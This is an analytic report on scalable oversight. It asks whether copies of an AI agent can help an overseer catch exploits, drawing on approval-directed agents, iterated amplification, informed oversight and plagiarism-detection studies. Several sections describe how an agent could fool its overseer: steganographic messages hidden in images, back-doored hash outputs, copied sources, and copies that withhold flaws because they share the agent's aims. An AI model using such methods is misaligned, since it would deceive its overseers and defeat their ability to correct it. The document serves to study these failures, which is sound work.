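# Whether an overseer built from copies of an agent can recognize every exploit that agent can generate

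## The agent, the overseer and what counts as an exploit

Developers train many AI systems on ratings. The system proposes an action (a chess move, an answer to a question, a computer program), an evaluator scores it, and training makes highly scored actions more likely. This method requires an evaluator who can tell good actions from bad ones, and for some work no unaided person can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. An evaluator could in principle wait for the outcome, but measuring a policy's effect on economic growth would take years, which would make training very slow.

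Some proposals therefore have further copies of the system under evaluation help the evaluator. Proponents hope that the copies, being as clever as the system, will notice whatever it gets wrong. But making something with a hidden flaw may take much less skill than finding the flaw afterwards.

In this report, the "agent" is the AI system that proposes actions and learns from their ratings, and the "overseer" is the evaluator together with its assistants. A copy is another run of the agent's model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). It lacks the first run's working notes and random choices unless someone provides them, and much of the dispute depends on whether the copy has them.

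### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed the approval-directed agent in a December 2014 essay, which Arbital reproduces as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action that best serves some objective. Its designers would have to state an objective that remains sound across everything the agent might bring about, whereas Hugh only has to judge the next action.

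The drawback is that when Arthur plays chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. If a sacrifice is too deep for Hugh to understand, Hugh rates it poorly and Arthur passes it over. Christiano accepted that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able. He thought this was less restrictive than it sounds, because most of the rating is hypothetical, with Arthur predicting what Hugh would say. This hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than it is worth, can rate small internal steps (such as which line of play to explore next) as well as the final move, and can use fast computers, hindsight and many assistants.

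Christiano also expected approval-direction to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would become lackadaisical, and somebody would soon notice. This is the more contestable part of his case. As the essay itself notes, Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano suggested making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's mistakes. But that requires control over how Arthur thinks, which ratings of finished actions do not provide.

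Researchers still work with the idea. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a closely related method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which optimizes each action against a human's sense of whether it is generally good. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking (getting a high score by means nobody wanted) that unfolds over several steps. It is not meant to address cases where the human misjudges a single action, which a judge in MONA can do just as Hugh can.

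### Copies as assistants

Approval-direction may work best with a very capable overseer, and Christiano proposed bootstrapping to get one. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, that agent can help oversee one that is smarter still, and so on. In the simplest version, the overseer, Hugh, may consult a second copy of the agent, Arthur, while rating one of Arthur's proposals. Hugh oversees that copy too, again with Arthur's help. The advice is worthless early in training, but as Arthur improves, the two together judge better than Hugh alone, and Arthur learns from their judgments.

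Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training procedure, iterated amplification. They wrote Amplify^H(X) for a team made up of a human expert H and several copies of the current agent X. H breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H decides how to combine the answers. X is then trained to produce the team's answer directly, and copies of the improved X join H in the next team. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with network defence, where the team considers attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. At first X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone, but later H mostly coordinates the copies.

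The experiments covered five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the true answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can be stable and work with relatively few examples, at least on problems with a known way of splitting them.

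These results have little bearing on exploits, though, because X learned by imitating the team's answers and nobody rated anything. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximize a reward derived from the team. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called this version approval-based amplification and found it harder to trust. Perfect imitation would lead in the limit to an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Under approval-based amplification, models trained to win approval sit between the people at every level of the tree, and the training directly rewards a model for fooling the person who rates it. However, Hubinger also thought such models might come up with ideas no human would have had, which would be an advantage if people are better at recognizing good ideas than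 at producing them.

Defenders of copy-assisted oversight respond to the worry that an agent could fool its overseer by arguing that an overseer assisted by copies of the agent can find any flaw the agent can find. We call this the symmetry argument.

### Ratings, true values and exploits

Most of the notation here comes from Arbital's *Informed oversight*. Let x be the input, meaning the task and any material that comes with it, and let y be the action the agent proposes. B(x, y) is the rating the overseer gives, and the agent learns only from this rating. U(x, y) is the action's true value, meaning how good it is by the standard the overseer intends to apply, if that standard is applied without mistakes.

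Even when B and U differ, an agent that maximizes B can act as an agent maximizing U would. This happens if, given everything the agent knows, the expected rating of each possible action equals its expected true value. The action with the highest expected rating then also has the highest expected true value. Arbital calls such a rating an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent. On this account, an overseer's errors do harm only if the agent can predict them.

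B can also diverge from U because the rating scale is badly chosen. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact better and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and, say, 0.995 for stopping, Arthur stops, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99. Christiano's other remedy was to give a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knew to be safe. Both remedies change how Hugh rates actions, so neither helps when he cannot tell what he is rating.

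An exploit is an action whose rating B(x, y) is high although its true value U(x, y) is low. For example, a house seller paints over a damp wall before a survey, and the surveyor sees a clean wall and reports that the house is sound. The definition does not depend on intent, so this would still be an exploit if the seller had painted the wall as a matter of routine, without noticing the damp.

Whether an overseer can recognize exploits matters because an agent that seeks high ratings will use any rating error it can reach that earns a higher rating than honest work. The agent can then routinely exploit an error so rare that randomly chosen actions would almost never trigger it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of an agent trained on how satisfied its users say they are, which may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the users into giving high ratings.

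### Finding, confirming and recognizing

"Seeing" a flaw can mean finding it, confirming it or recognizing it. Finding a flaw means discovering it by one's own search, as when a house seller moves a wardrobe and sees a dark stain behind it. Confirming a flaw means checking one that somebody else has pointed out. If a neighbour tells the surveyor to hold a moisture meter against the north corner, the check takes about a minute. Recognizing a flaw means telling from the action alone that it is flawed. If the seller has painted over the stain and nobody mentions it, the surveyor has to judge the house as it now stands.

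An overseer can recognize an exploit by finding the hidden flaw, if it has time to check every part of the agent's output. It might also recognize one from signs that something is wrong, without knowing where the flaw is. But it cannot see the output as it was before the agent hid the flaw. The agent may be no better than the overseer at detecting flaws and still know about this one, because it saw the flaw before hiding it.

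An overseer that reliably confirms flaws when they are pointed out may still fail to recognize an exploit when nobody points it out. A copy of the agent may also fail to recognize a flaw that it would have found itself in the agent's position. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, addresses the problem of how to discourage a class of forbidden actions when it is hard to tell from an action alone whether it belongs to the class.

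### Why checking seems easier than finding

Most people intuitively expect the overseer to have the advantage. Hubinger calls it a standard maxim that evaluating behaviour is generally easier than producing it. For example, a hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a filled-in grid can be checked in a few minutes by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once.

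Computational complexity theory includes a precise idea related to this maxim. Vadhan's *Computational Complexity* describes the field as an attempt to separate problems that have efficient algorithms from those that are inherently intractable. "Efficient" usually means polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. For example, the question of whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size can be completed is in NP, and the completed grid is the certificate.

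Every question in P is also in NP, but whether NP contains anything more is an open problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that it does is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If the conjecture is true, some questions have answers that are quick to check but, in the worst cases, slow to find, which seems to favor overseers.

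Membership in NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. Consider formulas built from variables that can be true or false. The formula "a and not b" has a solution, a true and b false, which anyone can check at a glance. The formula "a and not a" has none. With a hundred variables, there are 2^100 possible assignments, about 10^30. Someone who claims that such a formula has a solution can prove it by showing one. Someone who correctly claims that it has none may have no short proof to show, because nobody knows a kind of short evidence that works for every unsolvable formula. The class coNP consists of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this formula unsolvable?" is one of them, since a solution proves the "no". Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, though this too is unproven. If they do differ, some true claims of the form "none exists" have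 no short certificate.

Suppose, generously, that every flaw w in an action y is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Then y is flawed if some w passes the test, and that w is the certificate. An overseer who gives y a high rating is claiming that y is sound, meaning that no w passes. The Sudoku is a misleading guide because its rules list every way in which a finished grid can be wrong, and no such list exists for an economic policy or a large program.

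Some claims that something does not exist have certificates. For example, a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and there are short proofs of primality that a computer can check quickly. A certificate that no flaw exists may therefore sometimes be possible, but the overseer is not guaranteed one.

One-way functions, which recur throughout this subject, are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient method can reliably find that input or any other with the same output. The standard candidate is multiplying two primes. Working out 1931 × 3571 = 6,895,601 on paper is easy, but recovering the factors by dividing by each prime in turn takes nearly three hundred attempts. For well-chosen primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method can factor the product in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. Much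 of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would show that P and NP differ, but proving that P and NP differ is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. P and NP could differ because of a few rare hard cases, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on typical ones.

Someone who chooses primes and multiplies them already knows the factors of the product. Her equally gifted twin, shown only the product, has to factor it, which is harder than multiplying.

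## The argument that copies of the agent can see whatever it sees

The twin who has to factor the product is missing two numbers. If somebody tells her the primes, she can confirm them with one multiplication. Defenders of copy-assisted oversight can accept the example and reply that it describes a poorly equipped overseer, whereas their claim concerns an overseer that has whatever the agent has. Written out in steps, the symmetry argument is:

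1. An agent that seeks high ratings can deliberately choose an exploit only if it can tell that the overseer will rate the action above its true value.
2. A copy of the agent has the same abilities and the same knowledge, so the copy can tell this as well.
3. The overseer consults copies before it rates the action, and they report what they see.
4. Once the overseer hears of a flaw, it lowers the rating to match.

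If all four steps hold, no exploit that the agent could deliberately choose keeps its high rating, and training gives the agent no reason to look for one. This conclusion is quite limited, because the steps don't cover exploits that the agent happens on without knowing that they are exploits.

### Perfect reasoners

The cleanest version of the argument comes from *Adequate oversight*, a February 2016 essay by Christiano. He supposed that the agent and the overseer are both perfect Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities correctly when they learn something and immediately see everything that follows from it. He also supposed that the overseer is strictly better informed, so that when it rates an action it knows everything the agent knew when acting, and more. Under these conditions, an agent that maximizes its expected rating is in effect making a good-faith effort to maximize true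 value.

The derivation is short, though it also needs the two to start from the same probabilities. Write I_A for what the agent knows when it acts, I_O for what the overseer knows when it rates, and E[U | I] for the expected value of U given information I. Leaving out the input x, which both can see, the overseer rates an action y at its expected true value:

B(y) = E[U(y) | I_O]

The agent may not know all of I_O, so it has to go by the rating it expects:

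E[B(y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(y) | I_O] | I_A ] = E[U(y) | I_A]

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations, which requires I_O to include everything in I_A. The best guess at what a better-informed person will estimate is one's own estimate. Suppose a man thinks rain is 70% likely and is about to ask a forecaster who knows everything he knows and more. He should expect her answer to be 70% on average, because if he expected 80%, he should already think rain is 80% likely.

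So for every action, the rating the agent expects equals the agent's own expectation of the action's true value, which makes the rating an efficient estimate in Arbital's sense. The overseer can still be wrong about a particular action, but the agent cannot predict in which direction.

In one example, the overseer is no better informed than the agent, which has to choose between action a, driving over a bridge, and action b, taking a long detour. Action a is worth 1 if the bridge is safe and 0 if it is not, while b is worth 0.6 either way. Both think the bridge is 70% likely to be safe, so the overseer rates a at 0.7 and b at 0.6. The agent picks a, which is the right choice given what they know.

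Now suppose the bridge is in fact unsafe. The outcome depends on who has found out:

| Who knows the bridge is unsafe | Rating of a | Rating of b | Agent's choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 0.6 | a | 0 |
| Only the overseer | 0 | 0.6 | a | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 | b | 0.6 |
| Only the agent | 0.7 | 0.6 | a | 0 |

If neither the agent nor the overseer knows that action a is worthless, a is still the better bet. If only the overseer knows, the agent chooses a in good faith and the overseer rightly gives it a low rating. If only the agent knows, it takes a anyway, because a earns 0.7 and the detour earns 0.6.

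Checking the overseer's track record would not reveal this. If an agent always learns the bridge's condition but proposes a either way, its proposal gives the overseer no information about the bridge, and 0.7 remains the correct estimate. Over many bridges, the rating of a and its true value both average 0.7. An agent that used its knowledge to cross the safe bridges and avoid the others would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The overseer is perfectly calibrated and still loses 0.18 per bridge.

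The same gap in knowledge can also prevent good actions. If both had started at 50% and the agent then learned that the bridge was safe, it would still take the detour, because the overseer would rate the crossing at only 0.5. Arthur similarly passes over the chess sacrifice because Hugh cannot follow it.

Christiano's model gives a real result about information, but it assumes perfect reasoners and so leaves out the difficulty the twin faces. A perfect reasoner, shown a product of two large primes, would know the factors at once, because they follow from the product. In the model, then, an agent can gain an advantage over its overseer only by learning something about the world, whereas a real agent can also do so by computing a one-way function whose input the overseer can't recover. For real systems, the argument needs another reason to think the overseer knows what the agent knows.

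### Two parts of one model

That reason could be that the agent and the overseer's assistant are physically the same network. Christiano defended an argument of this kind in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He began with a simple account of training, in which developers sample some of a system's decisions at random, evaluate them with the help of AI assistants, and reward the system based on those evaluations. Suppose they evaluate well enough that any action the system knows people would reject on reflection predictably gets a low reward. Then, as far as the system can tell, the rewards rank actions by how good they are.

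Alfour asked how the assistants could judge plans that are too dangerous to try out. He imagined an assistant and its humans who together can judge plans reaching one day ahead. The agent learns to avoid bad plans of that length. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will go badly wrong much later, and the overseer approves it.

Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain how the agent can plan years ahead. The agent has never carried out a plan that long either, so something must have let it extend its planning from days to years. It might use deductive reasoning or repeat a planning step more times than it did in training. He asked Alfour to name a mechanism that would help the agent devise the plan but wouldn't help the assistant understand it.

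The design he had in mind makes this a hard question. The assistant is a "head", an additional output stage on the agent's own network, and training shapes the network's internals for both jobs. The agent earns reward when a human judges that its plans would have good consequences, and the assistant earns reward when a human judges its answers to be accurate, such as a prediction of how a room's temperature will change if someone turns on a machine. The human consults the assistant when making both judgments. The agent and the assistant also see the same data. If the agent uses a calculator, both see the result, and if consulting the calculator looks risky beforehand, the assistant can help the human give that step a low reward.

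Alfour's first answer was that the agent would learn by acting in the real world. After enough varied tasks, it might learn to invent new methods quickly, without having to store them in its weights. His example was a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries ten, but only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the assistant learns from the same episodes, so it can use the tenth technique to understand plans just as the agent can use it to make them.

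This reply is convincing for anything that ends up in the shared weights or the shared record. It is weaker for methods the agent keeps somewhere else, a possibility Alfour mentioned but did not press. If the agent works out a method halfway through a task and keeps it in its notes, the assistant has the method only if someone passes on the notes. Christiano's design includes sharing data from the environment, but developers have to choose to do this. Christiano noted that a plan by Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment work at OpenAI, differed on this point.

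Alfour's second answer was that the agent might stop being the system that matters, either because it writes a successor or because it becomes so entangled with tools and other parts of its environment that the larger whole does the predicting and acting. An assistant that knows everything the agent believes would then know little about what the whole will do. Christiano thought this mostly postponed the question. If aligning the first system is hard because it will build a second that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why the second is hard. But he accepted that a network working with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the network, and that such a system could in principle disempower everyone without representing that fact internally. This is a substantial concession, because a copy of the network would not represent that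 fact either and so could not report it.

Christiano also gave a reason to expect the assistant to be as accurate as the agent. Training could always make the assistant report what the agent implicitly believes, so it should settle on another way of answering only if that way scores better. But a human scores the answers while relying on the assistant, so an answer that persuades the human can score better than one that reports the agent's beliefs. The argument therefore assumes some of the reliable judgment it is meant to establish. Christiano was well aware of this gap, and described his own research as focused on cases where the agent understands something but the assistant does not use that understanding in its answers.

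### How robust the overseer has to be

An assistant that knows everything the agent knows may still not be enough if the agent is looking for the assistant's mistakes. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that developers should not build agents motivated by ratings. He gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluations, he has a reason to learn what fools her. According to Turner, an agent that cares about ratings has the same reason to learn what fools its overseer, whatever standard the overseer applies.

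Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates, not experimental results. He recommends abandoning schemes such as approval-directed agents and approval-based amplification rather than trying to rescue them with more or smarter graders. He makes an exception for approval-directed agents with very few possible actions, but thinks that three paragraphs of English are already enough to allow actions that would fool a grader.

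Turner's case against amplified overseers is clearest in an earlier essay, where he imagined enhanced humans spending 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. He argued that there are so many possible plans that some long sequence of commands must exist that would impair all of these people and make them stop early and write down an enormous number. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still could not be sure of evaluating a plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that only a perfectly robust procedure would be enough.

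Plans with twenty steps and ten options at each step illustrate Turner's point about numbers, since there are 10^20 of them. If the overseer badly overrates only one in a trillion, 100 million plans are still overrated, and an agent that compared every plan would choose one of them. But a realistic agent doesn't compare every plan. It finds only the errors that its own search can reach, and its copies can run the same kind of search.

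Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made a related objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He called the worry about fooling the evaluator an important argument, but denied that it ruled out the whole approach. A grader that is not fully robust, he wrote, can still be robust enough that the agent cannot exploit the errors it would make. He later added that a good grader would have access to the reasoning behind the finished plan as well as the plan itself, and perhaps to the agent's entire training history.

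This standard is much easier for an overseer to meet than Turner's, and it fits copy-assisted oversight better because the overseer's abilities grow with the agent's. Setting the standard does not show that any actual overseer meets it. Dai had drawn a comparison with charitable grant-makers, who know that many of the proposals they read are written to win them over and try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Nobody concludes from this that grant-making is doomed. Turner replied that funders have to deal with people who seek status and power because such people already exist, but someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add agents that optimize against the funders. He was especially worried about agents clever enough to write out how the funders decide. Grant-making is also reassuring mainly because applicants are not much cleverer than funders, and copies are supposed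 to ensure that the agent is not much cleverer than the overseer.

Shah's other objection was to Turner's alternative of giving the agent good values of its own. Developers would have to instil those values, and errors of judgment can spoil that process too. If they want an agent that values diamonds but reward it for a plan that produced pictures they mistook for diamonds, they may train an agent that values pictures. In the schoolboy example, Shah asked why the mother would not end up with a son who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

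Turner answered that the two agents treat errors differently. An agent that values diamonds may stumble on a plan that only seems to produce them, but it wants to avoid this, whereas an agent that values ratings looks for such plans. Shah was not persuaded that the contrast is so sharp. He described an agent running fleets of diamond factories and considering a change that saves energy but adds impurities. With so many factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth a great deal, so the agent's search for efficiency keeps producing changes that test the limits of what counts as a diamond, and the agent has to protect its concept of a diamond from them.

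Turner seems right that motive affects how many of the overseer's errors an agent will find, since an agent that looks for errors will find more than one that comes across them by chance. But Shah's pictures of diamonds show that even if the motive changes, the overseer must still be able to recognize a bad action during training. The two also disagreed less about training than the length of their exchange suggests. Turner says he is criticizing agents that aim for high evaluations, and he does not object to rewarding agents during training. He agreed with Shah that amplification would in practice produce agents with goals other than high ratings. On that view, the main danger of an undetected exploit is that it shapes those goals.

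How hard the agent tries to exploit the overseer also depends on the training setup. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that directly supplies its training signal, as the assistant does in Christiano's design. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example if the helper only inspects it for signs of unwanted goals. The risk also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computing power it has for developing an exploit. FAR AI suggests that iterated amplification might, in the best case, let developers control the optimization so that it explicitly avoids inputs that could be adversarial. This seems more plausible when the agent imitates the amplified team than when it is trained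 to win the team's approval.

### What the argument depends on

The symmetry argument holds only if the copy knows as much as the agent about the particular action under review. Identical weights guarantee the same general abilities and background knowledge, but not knowledge of what the agent learned or chose while producing this action. A copy that has not inspected the bridge still thinks the crossing is 70% likely to be safe, even though it is as good at inspecting bridges as the agent that did. This may not matter if the copy can inspect the bridge itself, but it does matter when the agent has a private fact, one that nobody can feasibly recover from the action.

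The argument also requires that the agent or a copy know about the flaw, or at least be able to find it. In the first step, an agent chooses an exploit because it can tell that the overseer will overrate that action. But training reinforces whatever scored well, including actions whose flaws neither the agent nor any copy has noticed. An agent that searches for high predicted ratings without considering what the actions are really worth can also choose such actions.

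A copy that sees a flaw must also report it, and it may be unwilling to even if it is as capable as the agent. Christiano named two main ways his account of training could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce a model that earns high rewards only to pursue its own long-term aims later. Copies of that model would share its aims and might have good reason not to report a flaw that serves those aims. A less extreme possibility is that a copy has simply learned to give answers that people find convincing.

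Finally, the copies must not all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten copies has a 50% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they share a misconception and so succeed or fail together, the probability is still 50%, and consulting a thousand copies would not lower it. Developers can vary the questions they ask and the material they provide, which may make some of the errors independent. Varying the weights as well would weaken the case for symmetry, because a copy is supposed to see what the agent sees by virtue of having the same weights.

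## Actions that are easy to build and hard to check

An agent can give itself private knowledge by starting from something hidden and building an action around it. A copy that sees only the finished action has to work backwards to find what was hidden, like the twin who was shown only the product of two primes.

The agent must choose what it hides at random. If its choices were predictable, the overseer could give a copy the same task and see what the copy hid. The range of choices must also be vast, because the overseer could try every string if there were only ten. When a copy makes its own random choice from a vast range, it will almost never choose the same string as the agent.

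### When the honest agent has something to show

A Sudoku is easy to check when the solver hands over the whole grid, but in an Arbital example, the solver hands over only part of it.

Imagine a 100 × 100 Sudoku with so few starting numbers that it has many solutions. The agent fills in the whole grid and outputs the top ten rows, which are good if at least one full solution contains them. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will almost certainly have different top rows, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the agent's rows are good. To check them, the overseer has to fill in the other ninety rows starting from the agent's ten. If the agent made up its rows without solving the puzzle, this may be impossible, and the overseer could search for a very long time without finding out whether it is.

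The private fact here is the rest of the grid. If the agent shares it, the overseer needs only 300 checks, one for each row, column and box.

Arbital's next case uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits and was designed to be one-way. A good action is any string y that equals O(111x) for some x, where O is the hash function and 111x is 111 followed by x. An honest agent picks x, computes the hash and outputs it. A lazy agent outputs 256 random bits, which look the same. If the overseer sees only y, it has to rate the two alike, so training gives the agent no reason to compute the hash. But if the agent also hands over x, the overseer can check y by computing one hash.

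In both cases the honest agent has a certificate and gains by showing it. The overseer can therefore require the certificate before giving a high rating, and it doesn't need copies of the agent.

### When only guilt has a short proof

If the rule is reversed, y must not be the hash of 111 followed by a short string x, say one of 100 bits. The honest agent tosses 256 coins and outputs the result. At most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible strings break the rule, so its chance of hitting one by accident is at most about 1 in 10^47. It knows of no x that would produce y, but it cannot prove to the overseer that none exists. A cheating agent that chose x first and then output O(111x) does know such an x, but revealing it would prove that the agent broke the rule.

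In Arbital's more realistic version, an agent must draw pictures of cats without including steganographic messages (messages concealed inside something innocent). A digital picture stores colors as numbers, and changing the last binary digit of each number makes no visible difference. Suppose those digits are random in an honest agent's pictures. A cheating agent can replace them with a message encrypted under somebody's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but not to decrypt them. With a suitable method of encryption, the result looks like random digits to anyone without the matching private key.

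The cheating agent doesn't have the private key either. If it lost its notes and came across the picture again, it couldn't read its own message, or even tell that there was one. It knows about the message only because it remembers hiding it, and a copy doesn't have that memory. According to Arbital, the overseer must give all the cat pictures the same score. It either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward pictures without them.

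The last of the five cases is plagiarism, which Christiano discussed in his March 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem*. The agent has to write an original critical analysis using the books in a library so large that the overseer can look at only a small fraction of it. An agent that copies from an obscure book knows which book it used, but an honest agent would have to show that its essay doesn't match any book in the library.

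| The action | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The rest of the grid | None known in general |
| A string that must be the hash of an input of a given form | The input | None known |
| A string that must not be such a hash | None known | The input |
| A picture that must carry no hidden message | None known | The message and the random choices used to encrypt it |
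| An essay that must not be plagiarized | None known | The source |

In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano divided its examples into two groups. In the first, the answer has a justification, and he wrote that it is easy to give the agent a reason to reveal it. In the second, there is a short proof only that something is bad, so the overseer needs a way to elicit the negative arguments. The agent has no incentive to supply them, and a copy that sees only the action doesn't have them. He added that realistic settings will have many arguments on both sides. Few real actions will be as simple to judge as the two hash cases, where the judgment depends on a single string.

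### How hard it is to find a plagiarized source

Plagiarism is the only one of the five cases on which researchers have gathered much evidence, and the results are mixed. In an early study, experts who had not been told to suspect copying judged model-written research proposals more novel than human ones. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports a later study in which 13 experts were told to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 proposals and papers written by language models. They found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) copied a method outright or borrowed much of it without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed these findings. The figure was 36% when cases in which the source authors could not be reached were included. There was no matching search of human-written proposals, so the numbers don't show that models plagiarize more than people do.

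The study also comes close to testing whether a copy can catch the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 36 of the documents, and the same model had already screened them for plagiarism. For each proposal, it searched an academic database, picked the ten most similar papers and compared each with the proposal. This screening removes only about 1% of proposals, and every document that the experts scored as a direct copy had passed a check of this kind. The model may have failed to find the right paper, which would be a failure to find a private fact, or it may have found the paper and missed the resemblance, which would not.

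Other results suggest that finding the source can be feasible. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four genuine papers into a new one, and the competitors' programs had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. Across 200 such papers, the best program's top ten results contained 85.4% of the true sources on average, and its top hundred contained 96.3%. Its first result was nearly always a true source. The program searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages. The organizers had also noticed that models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, so numbers carried over from a source can reveal it.

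The competition was easier than an overseer's job in two ways. Every paper in it was plagiarized, so the programs never had to decide whether a paper was plagiarized. The organizers had also favored papers in which traces of the sources could still be recovered, whereas an agent trained against a detector would learn to remove them. Still, comparing an essay with 100,000 articles is routine for a computer. If the overseer has the same library as the agent, its copies can split up the search, so the agent may not be the only one who can identify a copied source.

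An agent can also copy a source without knowing it, in which case it has no private fact to disclose. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that misattribution can be intrinsic to how language models generate text and need not reflect anyone's intent.

### Christiano's oracle model

A library can always be searched with enough effort, but in the same March 2016 essay, Christiano gave a simplified model in which the search is hopeless. The agent and the overseer can both query an oracle, a black box that takes in a string and returns another, and effort is measured only by the number of queries. Given an input x, an honest agent needs about 2^|x| queries to find a good action, where |x| is the length of x in bits. A cheating agent can instead pick a random string z, make a single query for O(zxx), the oracle's output for z followed by two copies of x, and submit the result.

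Suppose the task is to find a string y such that O(y) begins with x, where O is an oracle with a back door. Strings of the form O(zxx) always pass this test, but the overseer does not want strings obtained that way. Let x be 20 bits long and z 160 bits long. An honest agent tries random strings until one passes, which takes about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million. A cheating agent needs only one query, to compute O(zxx). Both agents' strings pass when the overseer runs the test, so the cheat could pass for honest work.

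To recognize the cheat from y alone, the overseer has to find the z used to produce it. Because the oracle's outputs are otherwise random, the overseer can do no better than try candidates one at a time, and there are 2^160 of them, about 1.5 × 10^48. A thousand copies, each making a billion queries a second, would need up to 5 × 10^28 years. But if somebody discloses z, the overseer can query the oracle on zxx, compare the answer with y and confirm the cheat at once.

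The overseer would have almost no chance of finding z even with enough computing power to redo the honest task a trillion trillion times, so its failure here isn't due to being less able than the agent. The agent also has an incentive to cheat, because cheating takes fewer queries. If both actions earn the same rating and each query lowers its reward even slightly, the agent does better by cheating, and an agent limited to a thousand queries will rarely manage anything else.

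The model's weak point is its assumption that there is a harmful option that is easy to build and undetectable. Real tasks may seldom offer one. The black box is also an idealization, although cryptographers have proved related results about programs whose code anyone can read.

### Rewarding variety and punishing rare detections

Some proposals are meant to discourage such cheats without the overseer having to recognize them. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* suggests rewarding the agent for the entropy of its actions, a measure of how widely a random choice spreads over the possible outcomes, as well as for their ratings. This seems to favor honesty in the case of the forbidden hashes, because an agent that picks a 100-bit x can produce at most 2^100 different strings, while one that tosses 256 coins can produce 2^256.

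Christiano objected that the overseer has to estimate this variety, usually by training a second model on the agent's outputs to judge how probable each one was. But the second model can't tell forbidden strings from permitted ones either, so it can't penalize bad actions without penalizing good ones. In the oracle model, he thought, the agent might settle on O(zxx) with a random z, which already looks varied. He also doubted that good actions are always more varied. Rewarding variety would favor buggy plans if a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can leave the other steps free to vary.

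Saunders instead accepts that the overseer will almost never catch a cheat. The overseer only needs a known chance of catching one, however small, and a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. Suppose the library holds a million books and the overseer compares each essay with ten chosen at random. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the one book the agent copied. If plagiarism gains the agent one point, a penalty of more than 100,000 points means that the agent loses points on average by copying.

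In the oracle model, the overseer would guess z at random and succeed once in 2^160 attempts, so the penalty would have to be about 1.5 × 10^48 points. That would still deter an agent that understood the rule and calculated its expected reward, but not one that learns from experience, because an agent that cheated a billion times would almost certainly never be caught. By comparison, an agent that plagiarized in each of a billion training episodes would be caught about 10,000 times, which is enough to learn from if the training can cope with such rare and enormous penalties.

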